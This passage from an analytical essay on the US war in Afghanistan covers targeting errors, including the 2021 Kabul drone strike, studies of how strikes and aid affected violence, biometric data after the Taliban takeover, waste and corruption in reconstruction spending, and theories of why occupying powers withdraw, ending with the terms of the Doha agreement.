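A much larger share of matches would be correct if the search started with a group that had a higher proportion of fighters. Of 1,000 men stopped near a bomb site, perhaps 100 are fighters. The same system would flag 95 of the fighters and nine other men, so 91 per cent of its matches would be correct. A second check of the 147,000, with the same error rates, would leave 45,125 fighters and 995 other people, so about 98 per cent of the remaining matches would be correct.

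But that calculation assumes that the errors in the two checks are independent. In Takhar, the phone records, the map of contacts and the aerial video all depended on the same mistake about a SIM card, so they could agree and still be wrong. A conversation with someone who knew Amanullah would have been an independent check.

Fingerprint matching, done properly, is wrong much less than 1 per cent of the time, but the meaning of a match is often less certain. A print on a bomb's battery might belong to the man who built the bomb or to the shopkeeper who sold the battery. GAO reports that worldwide, between 2008 and 2017, the Pentagon placed 213,000 people on its biometric watchlist, refused 92,000 people entry to bases, and captured or killed 1,700 with the help of biometric and forensic evidence. These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody has published how many people on the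 list were really enemies.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Three days after the bombing at Kabul airport's Abbey Gate, American forces expected another attack from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led the regional command, later said in a briefing that they had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours, and that a white Toyota Corolla had come up repeatedly (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

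As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed the car around the city for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International, and spent much of the day picking up and dropping off colleagues. At 4:51 p.m. he backed the car into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later a missile killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children.

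The analysts had fitted ordinary things to the attack they expected:

- The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out.
- Ahmadi collected a laptop bag from his boss. The airport bomber had used a computer bag.
- He filled large containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the analysts thought they held explosives.
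- The fireball after the missile hit seemed to confirm that the car held a bomb. It most likely came from a propane tank.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed confirmation bias. He said the reports of a threat were probably sound but analysts had tied them to the wrong house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. McKenzie had insisted in September that the first compound belonged to ISIS-K and that rockets came from it the next day. Even if so, the analysts misjudged Ahmadi. Micah Zenko, a political scientist quoted by The Intercept (2021), thought the earlier bombing and the president's public warning of another had primed the analysts to see a car bomb.

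McKenzie said both that the strike was "not a rushed strike" and that his forces had lacked time to study the target's pattern of life. Both can be true, because his forces followed the car for eight hours, which left little time to learn a man's habits. He argued that the case was a poor guide to ordinary strikes, in which analysts have days to watch. This is a fair point about time pressure but a much weaker defence of long observation, because the Takhar unit had months to watch.

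Said also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, though he noted that the child was easier to see without the pressure of the moment. Analysts reported within minutes of the strike that civilians might have died, and within three hours concluded that at least three children had, according to military documents obtained by the *New York Times* and cited by Truthout. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's day, and decided in December not to punish anyone.

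### What strikes did to later violence

The most favourable evidence on drone strikes comes from Pakistan. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi, 2016) compared weeks with and without strikes in each district of the tribal areas between 2007 and 2011. In weeks with strikes, militant attacks were fewer and less deadly, and militants attacked fewer tribal elders. The study could not test whether strikes brought militants more recruits. The CIA also did not time its strikes at random. If it struck when militants gathered to plan, for instance, they might have launched fewer attacks that week anyway.

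Asfandyar Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, used interviews and al-Qaeda documents to explain why the drone campaign in Waziristan did so much more damage after 2008 than before. He argues that the United States had learned much more about the people living there and was acting on that information faster. Militants who feared that any phone call or meeting might lead to a strike stopped calling and meeting, which made it hard to train men or run an organisation. Mir and Dylan Moore later estimated that the programme reduced attacks in the affected area by 9 to 13 a month, from about 21 a month in the year before. The strikes killed too few people to explain the whole fall, so Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear.

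Studies of Afghanistan suggest the opposite. Jason Lyall's working paper *Bombing to Lose?* used US Air Force records of nearly 23,000 air strikes and non-lethal "shows of force" between 2006 and 2011 to compare bombed places with similar places that had not been bombed. Insurgent attacks rose after strikes and stayed higher for at least 90 days. The rise was similar whether or not civilians had died. Lyall suggests the insurgents were trying to show villagers that bombing had not beaten them.

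Luke Condra and colleagues did find that civilian deaths and injuries led to more violence, in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). They studied more than 4,000 Afghan civilian casualties over 15 months, caused on the ground as well as from the air. An average incident caused by foreign troops harmed two civilians and led to about six more clashes in the district over the following six weeks. Their results may differ from Lyall's because they studied different kinds of incidents, and a family whose son dies at a checkpoint knows which soldiers to blame.

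A survey experiment helps to explain why the coalition's mistakes could damage it more than the Taliban's mistakes damaged the Taliban. In early 2011 Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai had interviewers question 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces. Asking men outright whether they supported the Taliban could have been dangerous and would have produced many false answers, so the interviewers asked about policies such as prison reform instead. They told some men that the Taliban backed the policy, others that the foreign forces did, and the rest nothing about who backed it. If men who were told that the foreign forces backed a policy liked it less than men who were told nothing, the difference measured dislike of those forces.

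Men who reported harm from foreign forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more. Harm from the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban only slightly and did not increase support for the foreign forces. The endorsements were assigned at random but the harm was not, so part of the difference may reflect the kinds of places where troops fought. The result still makes sense, since many villagers had relatives in the Taliban and could accept explanations for its violence that they would not accept from foreigners.

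These findings can all be right. Al-Qaeda in Waziristan was a small group of outsiders with specialists who were hard to replace. The Afghan insurgency had tens of thousands of fighters, and most of them could be useful by planting a bomb on a nearby road, without having to plan an operation abroad.

### What the tools achieved

The defenders' case is strongest on al-Qaeda. In October 2010 bin Laden wrote to a deputy urging al-Qaeda members to leave Waziristan because of aerial surveillance. A Taliban prisoner quoted in the Haymaker files called drones and bombing "hands down" the most frightening message his movement received. No group based in Afghanistan or Pakistan carried out another attack on the scale of 11 September, though many other measures also contributed to that.

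The tools also protected troops and sometimes found people who would otherwise have disappeared. DFBA, the military agency in charge of the biometric records, stresses that an enemy who changes his name still has the same fingerprints. GAO's *Defense Biometrics* (2012) describes how analysts could match a fingerprint on a bomb fragment to a man whom a patrol had scanned months before. After about 475 prisoners escaped from Kandahar's main jail in April 2011, soldiers and police used biometric records to help recapture about 35 of them, the *New York Times* reported. One was trying to join the Afghan security forces.

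Haymaker had poorer results, even though it had informants on the ground as well as drones. The documents make it possible to compare its raids with its air strikes over five months in 2012.

| | Raids | Air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 27 | 27 |
| Intended targets captured or killed | 13 | 19 |
| People captured | 61 | None listed |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |

Air strikes did better than raids by the military's measure, with 70 per cent hitting their target, compared with 48 per cent of raids. But the strikes killed about eight people for every intended target, and the military could not question the people it killed. It recorded the others, who were not necessarily civilians, as enemies killed in action. A former insider told The Intercept that it did so unless someone proved otherwise.

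In the campaign's own assessment, its effect on al-Qaeda's safe haven was "marginal". Strikes had killed about one al-Qaeda target a year, and the group could easily replace them. Bin Laden had recommended that his men go to Kunar because its mountains and trees would hide them.

### Why removing insurgents did not produce obedience

Even if analysts had identified everyone correctly, killing a Taliban commander would still have left the village with the same police, courts and local strongmen, and the Taliban could have promoted another man. The death might have given the government a chance to take over, but officials had to arrive, stay alive and treat people better than the Taliban had. Drones could locate Taliban judges, but the government in Kabul still had to send honest ones to replace them.

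Some operations made local government worse. Qazi Kabir, Amanullah's old rival in Takhar, won a seat in parliament two weeks after the air strike. Many people there assumed the Americans had backed him, though the US unit said it had never heard of him. A senior provincial official told Clark that the killing had left Kabir "stronger and more assured".

In Kunar's Korengal valley, a business rival falsely told American forces that a timber trader, Haji Matin, was a militant. The Americans bombed his house, killing several members of his family, and later turned one of his lumberyards into an outpost. Matin became a leading insurgent. The mistake came from an informant, the usual remedy for bad technical intelligence. An outsider needed to know which families were competing for the valley's timber before he could judge what a source told him.

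Raids killed fewer people than air strikes but brought armed men into homes at night. From September 2011 to September 2012, one special operations task force carried out more than 1,800 night operations and fired shots in fewer than 9 per cent of its missions. It captured or killed 1,239 targets and 709 of their associates, and recorded 14 incidents of civilian casualties, a number the former insider considered far too low. Raids by US-trained Afghan units caused similar grievances. ProPublica interviewed a widow in Nangarhar who had lost her sons in one of these raids and could get nobody to explain why.

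President Karzai demanded an end to night raids. In February 2013, after an operation in Kunar killed ten civilians, he also barred Afghan troops from calling in American air strikes. Both moves made political sense because Afghans expected him to protect them. Each time American forces ignored his complaints, they showed Afghans how little authority their president had.

### The biometric data after August 2021

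When the republic fell, its databases still held records on the people who had worked for it. The army and police payroll system alone had about half a million. The United States had paid for that system partly to stop commanders from claiming wages for soldiers who did not exist, so it included fingerprints and photographs along with family details. The Pentagon's central biometric database was in the United States and remained under American control, but the Taliban captured some of the handheld biometric devices.

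Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) reported that the Taliban controlled identity and payroll systems left by the republic. Its research suggested that they "may have already used the data in some cases". Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* considered it far from clear that the Taliban could read the records. Besides the servers and scanners, they would need passwords, software and people who knew how to use them, though some former government technicians stayed in their jobs.

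The Taliban had used biometrics before they took power. Local journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that insurgents were stopping buses and scanning passengers to find members of the security forces, whom they then killed. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, notes that nobody knows where the insurgents' data came from.

Many Afghans therefore had good reason to be afraid. A year after the takeover, Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* described people still in hiding. One man had never applied for an electronic identity card because he expected the information to reach armed groups. The United Nations had recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by mid-2023, but these do not show that the Taliban used the databases, because fighters could also find former soldiers by asking neighbours, searching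 homes or reading old employment papers.

American use of the data after the fall is much better documented. Pentagon staff took biometrics from about two-thirds of the Afghan evacuees at overseas staging bases and compared them with the watchlist, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2023). Analysts also reviewed the records of more than 84,000 evacuees and sent alerts about people they considered possible threats.

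## Why large US spending did not build a durable state

The United States paid for most of the government that was supposed to replace the Taliban's judges and tax collectors. American planners expected that if this government provided security, fair courts, roads, schools and clinics, Afghans would see it as legitimate and stop supporting the insurgency.

### The sums

Congress appropriated $144.7 billion for reconstruction before the Taliban takeover and almost $3.5 billion afterward, mostly for humanitarian relief. The total had reached $148.2 billion by June 2025, according to SIGAR, not counting the $763 billion spent fighting the war.

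About 60 per cent of the reconstruction money, or $88.8 billion, was for the Afghan army, police and other security programmes. Governance and development received $35.9 billion and humanitarian aid $7.1 billion. Another $16.3 billion paid for American agencies' own operations, including the embassy. Catherine Lutz, co-founder of the Costs of War project, said in Defense One's *The $148 billion failure* that the public had misunderstood reconstruction as basically humanitarian.

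Congress made these sums available, but not all of the money reached Afghans. Some went unspent, and much of the rest bought American equipment or paid foreign contractors. The Pentagon may have overstated its spending on the Afghan forces by as much as $9.1 billion, partly because it recorded money as spent when it had only moved it to another account. Only $17.3 billion passed through the Afghan government's budget, while US agencies spent more than $104 billion outside it. Bypassing the budget kept money away from corrupt ministries, but it gave honest ministers little say over most of the spending.

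### What SIGAR counted as waste

SIGAR identified between $26 billion and $29.2 billion of waste, fraud and abuse. Nearly all of it was waste rather than stolen money. The waste figures below are SIGAR's totals minus fraud and abuse.

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | Careless, extravagant or pointless spending, whether or not anyone broke the law | 1,160 | $24–27 billion |
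| Fraud | Gaining something of value by deliberate misrepresentation | 118 | $594 million |
| Abuse | Improper conduct, including misuse of office for personal gain | 49 | $1.3 billion |

Two sets of failed programmes account for $12 billion of the spending that SIGAR counted as waste. The United States spent $7.3 billion on fighting the drug trade, yet Afghanistan produced more than 90 per cent of the world's opium in 2018. The other $4.7 billion went to "stabilisation", meaning projects to keep insurgents from returning to districts that troops had cleared. SIGAR counted the full cost of these programmes because they did not work, even though much of the money may have gone where officials intended.

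In one of the smaller failures, the Pentagon paid $486 million for 20 transport planes that the Afghan Air Force barely flew, and 16 of them ended up as scrap worth $32,000.

The real total was probably higher, because SIGAR counted only what it had examined, and fraud is hard to prove in a war zone. But SIGAR's upper figure is only about a fifth of the reconstruction money, so the waste it found does not explain why the rest failed to produce a lasting government.

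### Too much money, too quickly

A country's absorptive capacity is the amount of aid it can take in before further money is wasted. Newsweek Pakistan's *U.S. watchdog says excess money has encouraged conflict* reports that John Sopko, who led SIGAR for most of its existence, said aid had exceeded Afghanistan's capacity in almost every year since 2002. In the 2010 fiscal year, Congress appropriated $16.6 billion, roughly the size of the Afghan economy. Much of that money never entered Afghanistan, so the comparison exaggerates how much arrived, but there were still too few Afghan engineers, accountants and reliable contractors to handle what did.

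American officials had reasons to keep spending. SIGAR's *Corruption in Conflict* (2016), quoted in WEIS Radio's *America's ultimate failure in Afghanistan* (2016), says that "limited oversight and strong pressures to spend" helped corruption grow. In 2009 the Pentagon began describing money as a weapons system, and senior officers often judged commanders by how much they spent from a fund for small local projects.

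The same pressure led to the construction of a $36 million headquarters in Helmand. The American general in charge of the troop surge there asked his superiors not to build it, because he already had suitable facilities. A more senior general rejected the request, saying it would not be "prudent" to cancel a project that Congress had already funded. Nobody ever used the building. Officers had reason to approve such projects, because refusing money made them look inactive and the results of a bad project often appeared after the officer who approved it had gone home.

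### Who won the contracts

The Afghans best placed to win contracts had militias, relatives in office or both. The United States had already allied with many of them to fight the Taliban. Government Executive's *U.S. Policies in Afghanistan Abetted Corruption on a Massive Scale* (2016) quotes SIGAR's view that US willingness to work with corrupt and abusive men was a new cause of corruption after 2001.

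These alliances also made enemies. The British general Nick Carter told SIGAR that the governor of Kandahar, Gul Agha Sherzai, "made us flatten a whole load of people he wanted to get rid of" by calling them Taliban. Some of the survivors joined the insurgency.

The fuel trade shows how contracts could lead to political power. In 2014 several families, including Mir Rahman Rahmani's, colluded to raise the price of US-funded fuel contracts by more than $200 million, according to SIGAR. Rahmani and his son bribed their way into parliament, where Rahmani later became speaker of the lower house. The US Treasury sanctioned both men in 2023, after the Afghan government had fallen.

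Kabul Bank, the country's largest private bank, lost about $982 million through loans to fictitious companies. The main beneficiaries of the fraud included a brother of President Karzai and a brother of his vice president. American money for soldiers' and police salaries regularly passed through the bank, which used it to meet withdrawals and so hid how little it had left. When the scheme collapsed in 2010, ordinary depositors saw that well-connected people could take their savings.

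### Payments for safe roads

American bases needed thousands of truckloads of supplies, and the military left contractors with much of the risk of delivering them. Under a $2.16 billion contract known as Host Nation Trucking, which began in 2009, Afghan trucking firms had to arrange their own security. They paid whoever controlled the road, which could be a militia commander who guarded convoys, a commander who would attack convoys if the firm did not hire him, or the Taliban.

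A congressional subcommittee chaired by John Tierney reported in 2010 that the contractors were paying tens of millions of dollars a year to local warlords. Its evidence of payments to insurgents was weaker. The Associated Press reported in 2011 that a military task force had reviewed $31 billion in contracts and estimated that about $360 million had reached insurgents, criminals and power-brokers. Most of that money went to criminals and power-brokers. The Taliban therefore probably received only a small share of American contract spending directly, though even that could have paid for many bombs.

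In one case SIGAR investigated, Kandahar trucking contractor Hikmatullah Shadman received nearly $71 million between 2010 and 2012 and overcharged by as much as $52 million. American officers suspected him of helping to finance the Taliban. His company pleaded guilty to conspiracy and bribery, not to funding insurgents, and six members of US Special Forces pleaded guilty to bribery and other offences. Karzai had intervened to unfreeze Shadman's accounts.

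Earlier Afghan kings, and at first the British, also paid for safe passage, but they dealt with chiefs they knew and could ask for political obedience in return. The Americans paid through contractors, often without knowing who received the money, and got little more than safe passage for their convoys.

### Police, courts and the Taliban's alternative

Half of Afghans reported paying a bribe for a public service in 2012, according to a survey by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Police took money at checkpoints, and officers who had bought their posts needed to recover the price. The formal courts were slow and corrupt, and favored litigants with money or powerful friends.

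American officials promoted these courts partly because they feared that traditional methods of settling disputes would violate human rights, but the courts often violated them too. Women who fled violent homes could face charges of sex outside marriage, and Human Rights Watch estimated in 2013 that about half the women in Afghan prisons were there for "moral crimes".

The Taliban offered a rougher but often more useful service. Their judges heard land and family disputes quickly, usually charged little, and had fighters to enforce their verdicts. Taliban officials taxed harvests and trucks, and often gave drivers receipts that other Taliban checkpoints accepted. In many districts they supervised clinics and schools that the Afghan government and its donors still paid for, so foreign aid helped the Taliban look like a government.

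The Washington Times (2016) reported Sopko's view that corruption led some Afghans to support the insurgents. He was probably right, though obeying the Taliban did not always mean approving of them, since refusing to pay could be dangerous. His successor, Gene Aloise, went further and called the republic "essentially a white collar criminal enterprise" in the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was 'a white collar criminal enterprise'*. That description is unfair to the teachers, nurses and soldiers who did their jobs, but it is more accurate about the people who controlled the republic's largest contracts.

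The record of Abdul Raziq, the police commander in Kandahar, is evidence against the view that abusive government always helps insurgents. Many people accused his forces of torture and murder, yet the American general Dan Bolger credited him with "absolute security" in the areas he controlled. Raziq received millions of American dollars and remained powerful until the Taliban assassinated him in 2018. He was brutal and kept order for years, but that order depended heavily on him.

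### A government that did not live on its own taxes

In 2020 the Afghan government collected about $2.28 billion in revenue and received about $8.6 billion in grants, according to World Bank figures cited by SIGAR. Donors paid for nearly 76 per cent of public spending.

A government that depends on taxes has to reach some understanding with taxpayers. It may offer them protection, services or a say in how it spends the money, and it loses income if too many of them stop cooperating. Kabul could pay its officials and soldiers with foreign money, without such a bargain. Its leaders had more reason to satisfy foreign donors and powerful men who might threaten the government than to satisfy farmers and shopkeepers. Abdur Rahman showed that a ruler can tax people without their consent, but he used his British subsidy to help build a state that could collect taxes itself.

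Donors could not credibly threaten to withdraw their money unless the Afghan government improved, because their war depended on that government's survival. In July 2010, police arrested Karzai's aide Mohammad Zia Salehi after a wiretap recorded him asking for a bribe to obstruct an investigation. Karzai ordered his release within hours, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. The *New York Times* reported that the CIA was paying Salehi, so one American agency may have been paying a man whom others wanted to prosecute.

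Elections could also have made leaders answer to Afghans, but only about 10 per cent of eligible voters took part in the 2019 presidential election. Officials took five months to declare Ashraf Ghani the winner, and he and his rival, Abdullah Abdullah, then held separate inaugurations on the same day.

Aid dependence did not make collapse certain. In the 1960s foreign aid also paid for much of the Afghan state, which stayed at peace while demanding little of the countryside. The post-2001 republic depended on donors too, but it was fighting the Taliban, who collected taxes and ran courts in the villages.

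### Aid that worked

The clearest gains were in health and schooling. By UN estimates, deaths before the age of five fell from about 129 per 1,000 births in 2000 to about 58 in 2020. Fewer than a million children, almost all boys, were in school in 2001. Official totals later reached about nine million, more than a third of them girls. These totals included many pupils who had stopped attending, but the increase was still very large.

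SIGAR is too pessimistic about health. It puts Afghan life expectancy in 2020 at 52.1 years, the lowest in the world, but UN estimates are about ten years higher. The gains in health and education also cost little by the standards of the war. US agencies committed $2.3 billion to health and $1.7 billion to education, together about 3 per cent of their reconstruction commitments, although other donors also paid a large share.

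Many buildings also outlasted the republic. In late 2024 SIGAR inspected 90 civilian sites that had cost at least $1.4 billion and found that Afghans were using 78 of them as intended. Three women's dormitories housed male students.

### The National Solidarity Programme

The National Solidarity Programme, Afghanistan's largest development programme, provided the best test of whether aid could win support for the government. It gave each village $200 per household, up to $60,000, for projects such as wells, roads and generators. In return, each village elected a council of men and women to choose and manage the projects.

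Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Randomized Impact Evaluation of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme*, studied 500 villages, 50 in each of ten districts. They paired similar villages and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the programme while the other waited, so any later difference between the groups was likely to come from the programme. Surveyors visited before the programme began in 2007, again after two years, and in 2011, when the villages had finished nearly all the projects.

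The programme improved access to drinking water and raised electricity use by about a quarter. More girls went to school, and more women and children saw a doctor. But irrigation and road projects achieved little, and the programme had no clear lasting effect on income or consumption.

Villagers viewed the government more favourably while the projects were under way, but much of this effect had faded by 2011. Men in the programme villages were also less satisfied with their local leaders by then, probably because the new councils and the traditional leaders had overlapping roles. Beath and colleagues concluded that legitimacy seemed to depend on regular services and contact with the people providing them, so a single well or generator was not enough.

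The researchers later measured violence using declassified US military reports of incidents within 15 kilometres of each village. *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2025) found that the programme reduced violence in the interior but increased it near the Pakistani border. *Development programs in war zones* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that violence fell and support for the government rose in eight districts, and that these effects lasted four years. The 2013 results combined all ten districts, which hid this difference.

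The researchers' explanation is that insurgents in the interior were mostly local men who needed food, shelter and information from their neighbours. A village that valued its new projects had more reason to refuse the insurgents that help. Near the border, more fighters came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan, so they could attack the projects without losing support they needed.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than that for the programme's overall effects. The researchers assigned the programme at random, but they could not randomise which villages were near the border. Both border districts were in one province, Nangarhar, and might have differed from the others in some unmeasured way. In an earlier paper, *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development*, the same researchers thought aid needed a minimum level of security to work. They later tested initial violence,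 ethnicity and opium growing as explanations and rejected them. None of the ten districts was in Helmand or Kandahar, where much of the war took place.

### Bad management or an impossible task

The experiment gives some support to the view that the United States mainly managed its money badly. The unused headquarters in Helmand cost more than a thousand village grants, which averaged about $33,000 each. Smaller sums, spent more slowly and under local control, could apparently improve both services and security in much of the country. Washington also chose to work with men like Sherzai and could have protected fewer of them from prosecution.

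Others think no outside power could have created legitimacy, however much it spent. Jacqueline Hazelton, formerly of the US Naval War College, told SIGAR that more resources would only have made a wrong-headed effort worse. Tierney, who had investigated the trucking payments, thought success would have required up to a million troops and colonial rule.

Aid did increase support for the government in eight of the ten districts, so "at any price" is too strong. But improving villagers' opinion of the government was easier than building a state that could fund itself. Better management would have saved billions and probably made the government less hated, but to replace the donors' grants in 2020, the government would still have needed almost five times its actual revenue. Peace would have considerably reduced the amount it needed, but it was taking the grants largely because it was at war.

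## Why the occupiers chose to leave

The Afghan republic depended on its donors' willingness to fund it, and foreign soldiers stayed only as long as their own governments were willing to keep them there. Britain in 1842, the Soviet Union in 1989 and the United States in 2021 all withdrew armies that could have gone on fighting.

### Mack's argument

The best-known explanation of such withdrawals comes from the political scientist Andrew Mack. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), he asked how France had lost in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam to enemies who could never have destroyed their armies.

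Mack began with the fact that insurgents in a poor country cannot invade the power occupying it. The insurgents fight a "total" war because the occupier already controls their homes. The occupier's survival is not in danger, so it fights a "limited" war and commits only a small part of its strength. According to Mack, the United States never had more than 0.25 per cent of its population in Vietnam. At the peak of its deployment in Afghanistan, the share was about 0.03 per cent.

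A limited war competes with everything else a government wants to do. People ask whether the money should go to hospitals and whether the bombing is moral, which hardly anyone asks in a war for survival. More people ask these questions as the years pass without victory, so the insurgents need only avoid defeat and keep inflicting losses.

If the occupier spreads its troops out to control territory, they are easy to attack, but concentrating them leaves the rest of the country unguarded. Sending more soldiers helps the military effort but makes the war harder to sustain at home. Bringing some back calms the public, though it weakens the force that remains. Eventually the quarrel over the war does its own damage at home, and the people who want to leave prevail.

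Mack thought dictatorships would go through the same process, but mostly inside the ruling elite. Events in Portugal soon supported him. In April 1974, after he had finished the article, officers there overthrew the government, largely over its African wars. Mack also called British withdrawal from Northern Ireland "a serious political option", but British troops stayed on operations there for another three decades.

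### Arreguín-Toft's alternative

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objected that a state's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about a war. A great power may persuade itself that its credibility depends on a distant ally, as the United States did in Vietnam. Mack's theory also does not explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weak sides have won more often since 1950.

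Arreguín-Toft argued that the match between the two sides' strategies decides the outcome. A direct strategy targets the enemy's capacity to fight, usually by attacking or blocking his army, while an indirect strategy targets his will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is the usual indirect defence. The indirect attack is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. When both sides use the same approach, the stronger side can use its power fully and should win quickly. When the approaches differ, the weaker side can avoid that power, so the war drags on and the weaker side should win.

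He tested this on wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He measured power by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's result because great powers have other commitments, and included a war if the stronger side still led by at least five to one. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side.

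Strong sides won 76 per cent of the same-approach wars, while weak sides won 63 per cent of the opposite-approach ones. The opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7. He coded four of the wars in Afghanistan as follows.

| War | Strategies | Result for the stronger side | Fits his rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1838–42 | Opposite | Loss | Yes |
| Britain, 1878–80 | Same | Win | Yes |
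| Britain, 1919 | Same | Win | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1978–89 | Same | Loss | No |

The Soviet army bombed and emptied villages that sheltered guerrillas, so by his rule it should have won. His partial explanation is that barbarism defeats guerrillas by destroying their sanctuary or popular support, and much of both had moved to Pakistan, beyond Soviet reach. He also thought barbarism always backfired when the aim was lasting political control.

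This exception is not the only one. His appendix includes 20 wars after 1950 in which the strong side failed and he could code the strategies. In 13 of them, the two sides used the same approach. The 13 include Vietnam, which he puts in the other group in a footnote. Even without Vietnam, the rule does not account for most of the recent defeats it was meant to explain.

The American war fits better if we count it as two wars. In 2001 the Taliban tried to hold front lines against American bombers and lost within weeks. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, treats the war as an American victory that took a few months. After that defeat, the Taliban switched to guerrilla warfare and won the longer war.

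Arreguín-Toft agrees with Mack that politics at home drives strong states out, but says this happens only after victory has taken longer than they expected. He mainly explains which wars become long, while Mack mainly explains what happens to a government once it is in a long war.

### How small the costs were

If rising deaths and spending wear down an occupier's will, the decision to leave should come when they are highest. The table uses the totals given earlier for both. The yearly Soviet deaths come from an official count published in 1989, which is slightly lower than later totals, and the figure for Soviet spending is especially rough.

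| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average military deaths a year | About 1,600 | About 120 |
| The same, per million people at home | About 6 | About 0.4 |
| Worst year | About 2,300 (1984) | About 500 (2010) |
| Deaths in the year its leaders agreed to leave | About 1,900 (1985) | About 10 (2020) |
| Average yearly cost as a share of the economy | About 0.3% | About 0.3%, and 0.7% at the peak |

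Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was close to exhaustion. Relative to population, Soviet soldiers died at about 15 times the American rate, and the Soviet Union stayed less than half as long. Mack would expect the country with the higher death rate to leave sooner, but two cases with very different governments cannot prove much.

The timing of the American withdrawal is harder to explain with Mack's argument. American deaths had fallen by about 98 per cent from their peak when the United States agreed to leave. Mack wrote that leaders in these wars concede "because they have no choice", but Biden plainly had a choice, since he faced no mass protest movement and there was no draft.

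Leaders may withdraw over small losses because they weigh them against what they expect to gain. Even ten deaths and tens of billions of dollars a year are too much for a war that a president thinks is achieving nothing. But small losses also make it easy to put off leaving. Leaders who stay can pass the problem to a successor and avoid being blamed if the client government falls after a withdrawal.

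Most citizens were also well insulated from the war. Biden pointed out that less than one per cent of Americans served in the armed forces. Soviet censors kept most casualties out of the newspapers, and officials often discouraged families from naming Afghanistan on gravestones.

It may therefore matter that the men who ended these wars had not started them, so none had to admit that his own decision to invade had been wrong. Ellenborough inherited Auckland's war, Gladstone campaigned against Lytton's and won the election, Gorbachev inherited Brezhnev's, and Trump and Biden inherited Bush's.

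### What Washington thought was at stake

The attacks of 11 September made Afghanistan look like a matter of national safety, unlike the limited wars Mack describes. The Taliban could not reach the United States, but al-Qaeda, which they sheltered, had. In November 2001 only about one American in ten told Gallup that sending troops was a mistake.

Eight years later, President Obama still called sending 30,000 more troops a "vital national interest" (White House, *New Way Forward*, 2009). Approval of his handling of the war was then at new lows (The Washington Times, 2009), so polls alone did not determine policy.

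American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. The following month Obama announced that all 33,000 surge troops would be home by the next summer. The White House's *The Way Forward in Afghanistan* reported that 20 of al-Qaeda's top 30 leaders were dead, and WYSO's *Obama* (2011) quotes Obama as saying it was time for "nation building here at home". In a Pew survey that June, 56 per cent of Americans wanted the troops back as soon as possible, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. By early 2014, Gallup found Americans evenly split on whether the war had been a mistake from the start.

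Some of this loss of will came from the killing of Osama bin Laden, the man most Americans associated with the war, in May 2011. The Taliban were as dangerous to Kabul after his death as before it. Public opposition to the war was not strong enough to end it. Afghanistan was a minor issue in most later elections, so presidents were free to either leave or delay.

### The 2009 deadline

In December 2009, Obama promised that troops would start to come home in July 2011. He wanted to push Kabul to take over its own defence and to assure voters that the commitment would end. The pace of withdrawal was to depend on conditions, but most news coverage focused on the date.

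With a deadline set, a Taliban commander could conclude that he only needed to survive for a few years. Villagers had one more reason not to inform on the insurgents. Afghan officials had a reason to make money or find other protectors while the Americans were still there, and American officers had to show results quickly. The deadline therefore probably made cooperating with the government riskier just when the surge was meant to encourage it.

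The effect of announcing a withdrawal date is easy to exaggerate. The Taliban had been gaining ground for years before anyone announced one, and insurgents can guess that foreigners will go home. North Vietnam's leaders had been given no timetable in 1969, but Arreguín-Toft cites the historian George Herring's account that they expected American opinion to force a withdrawal and prepared to wait.

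American deadlines in Afghanistan were also unreliable. Obama promised that combat forces would leave by the end of 2014, but about 10,000 troops stayed, and Trump later sent several thousand more. The Diplomat's *Biden Announces Plan for US Exit From Afghan War* (2021) describes a cycle in which presidents promised withdrawal, then sent more troops to create the "conditions" for it, without ever achieving those conditions.

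### The Doha agreement

The deadline set in February 2020 was different because the United States agreed to it with its enemy, the Taliban. Zalmay Khalilzad, the American envoy, and Abdul Ghani Baradar of the Taliban signed the agreement in Doha, Qatar, on 29 February. The terms below come from the text attached to *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020), which the US ambassador sent to the UN Security Council.

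| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| First withdrawal | US forces down to 8,600, and American and allied troops out of five bases, within 135 days |
| Full withdrawal | All foreign troops, trainers, advisers and private security contractors out within 14 months |
| Prisoners | Up to 5,000 Taliban and 1,000 from "the other side" to go free by 10 March 2020 |
| Sanctions | Washington to aim for the removal of UN sanctions on Taliban members by 29 May and its own by 27 August 2020 |
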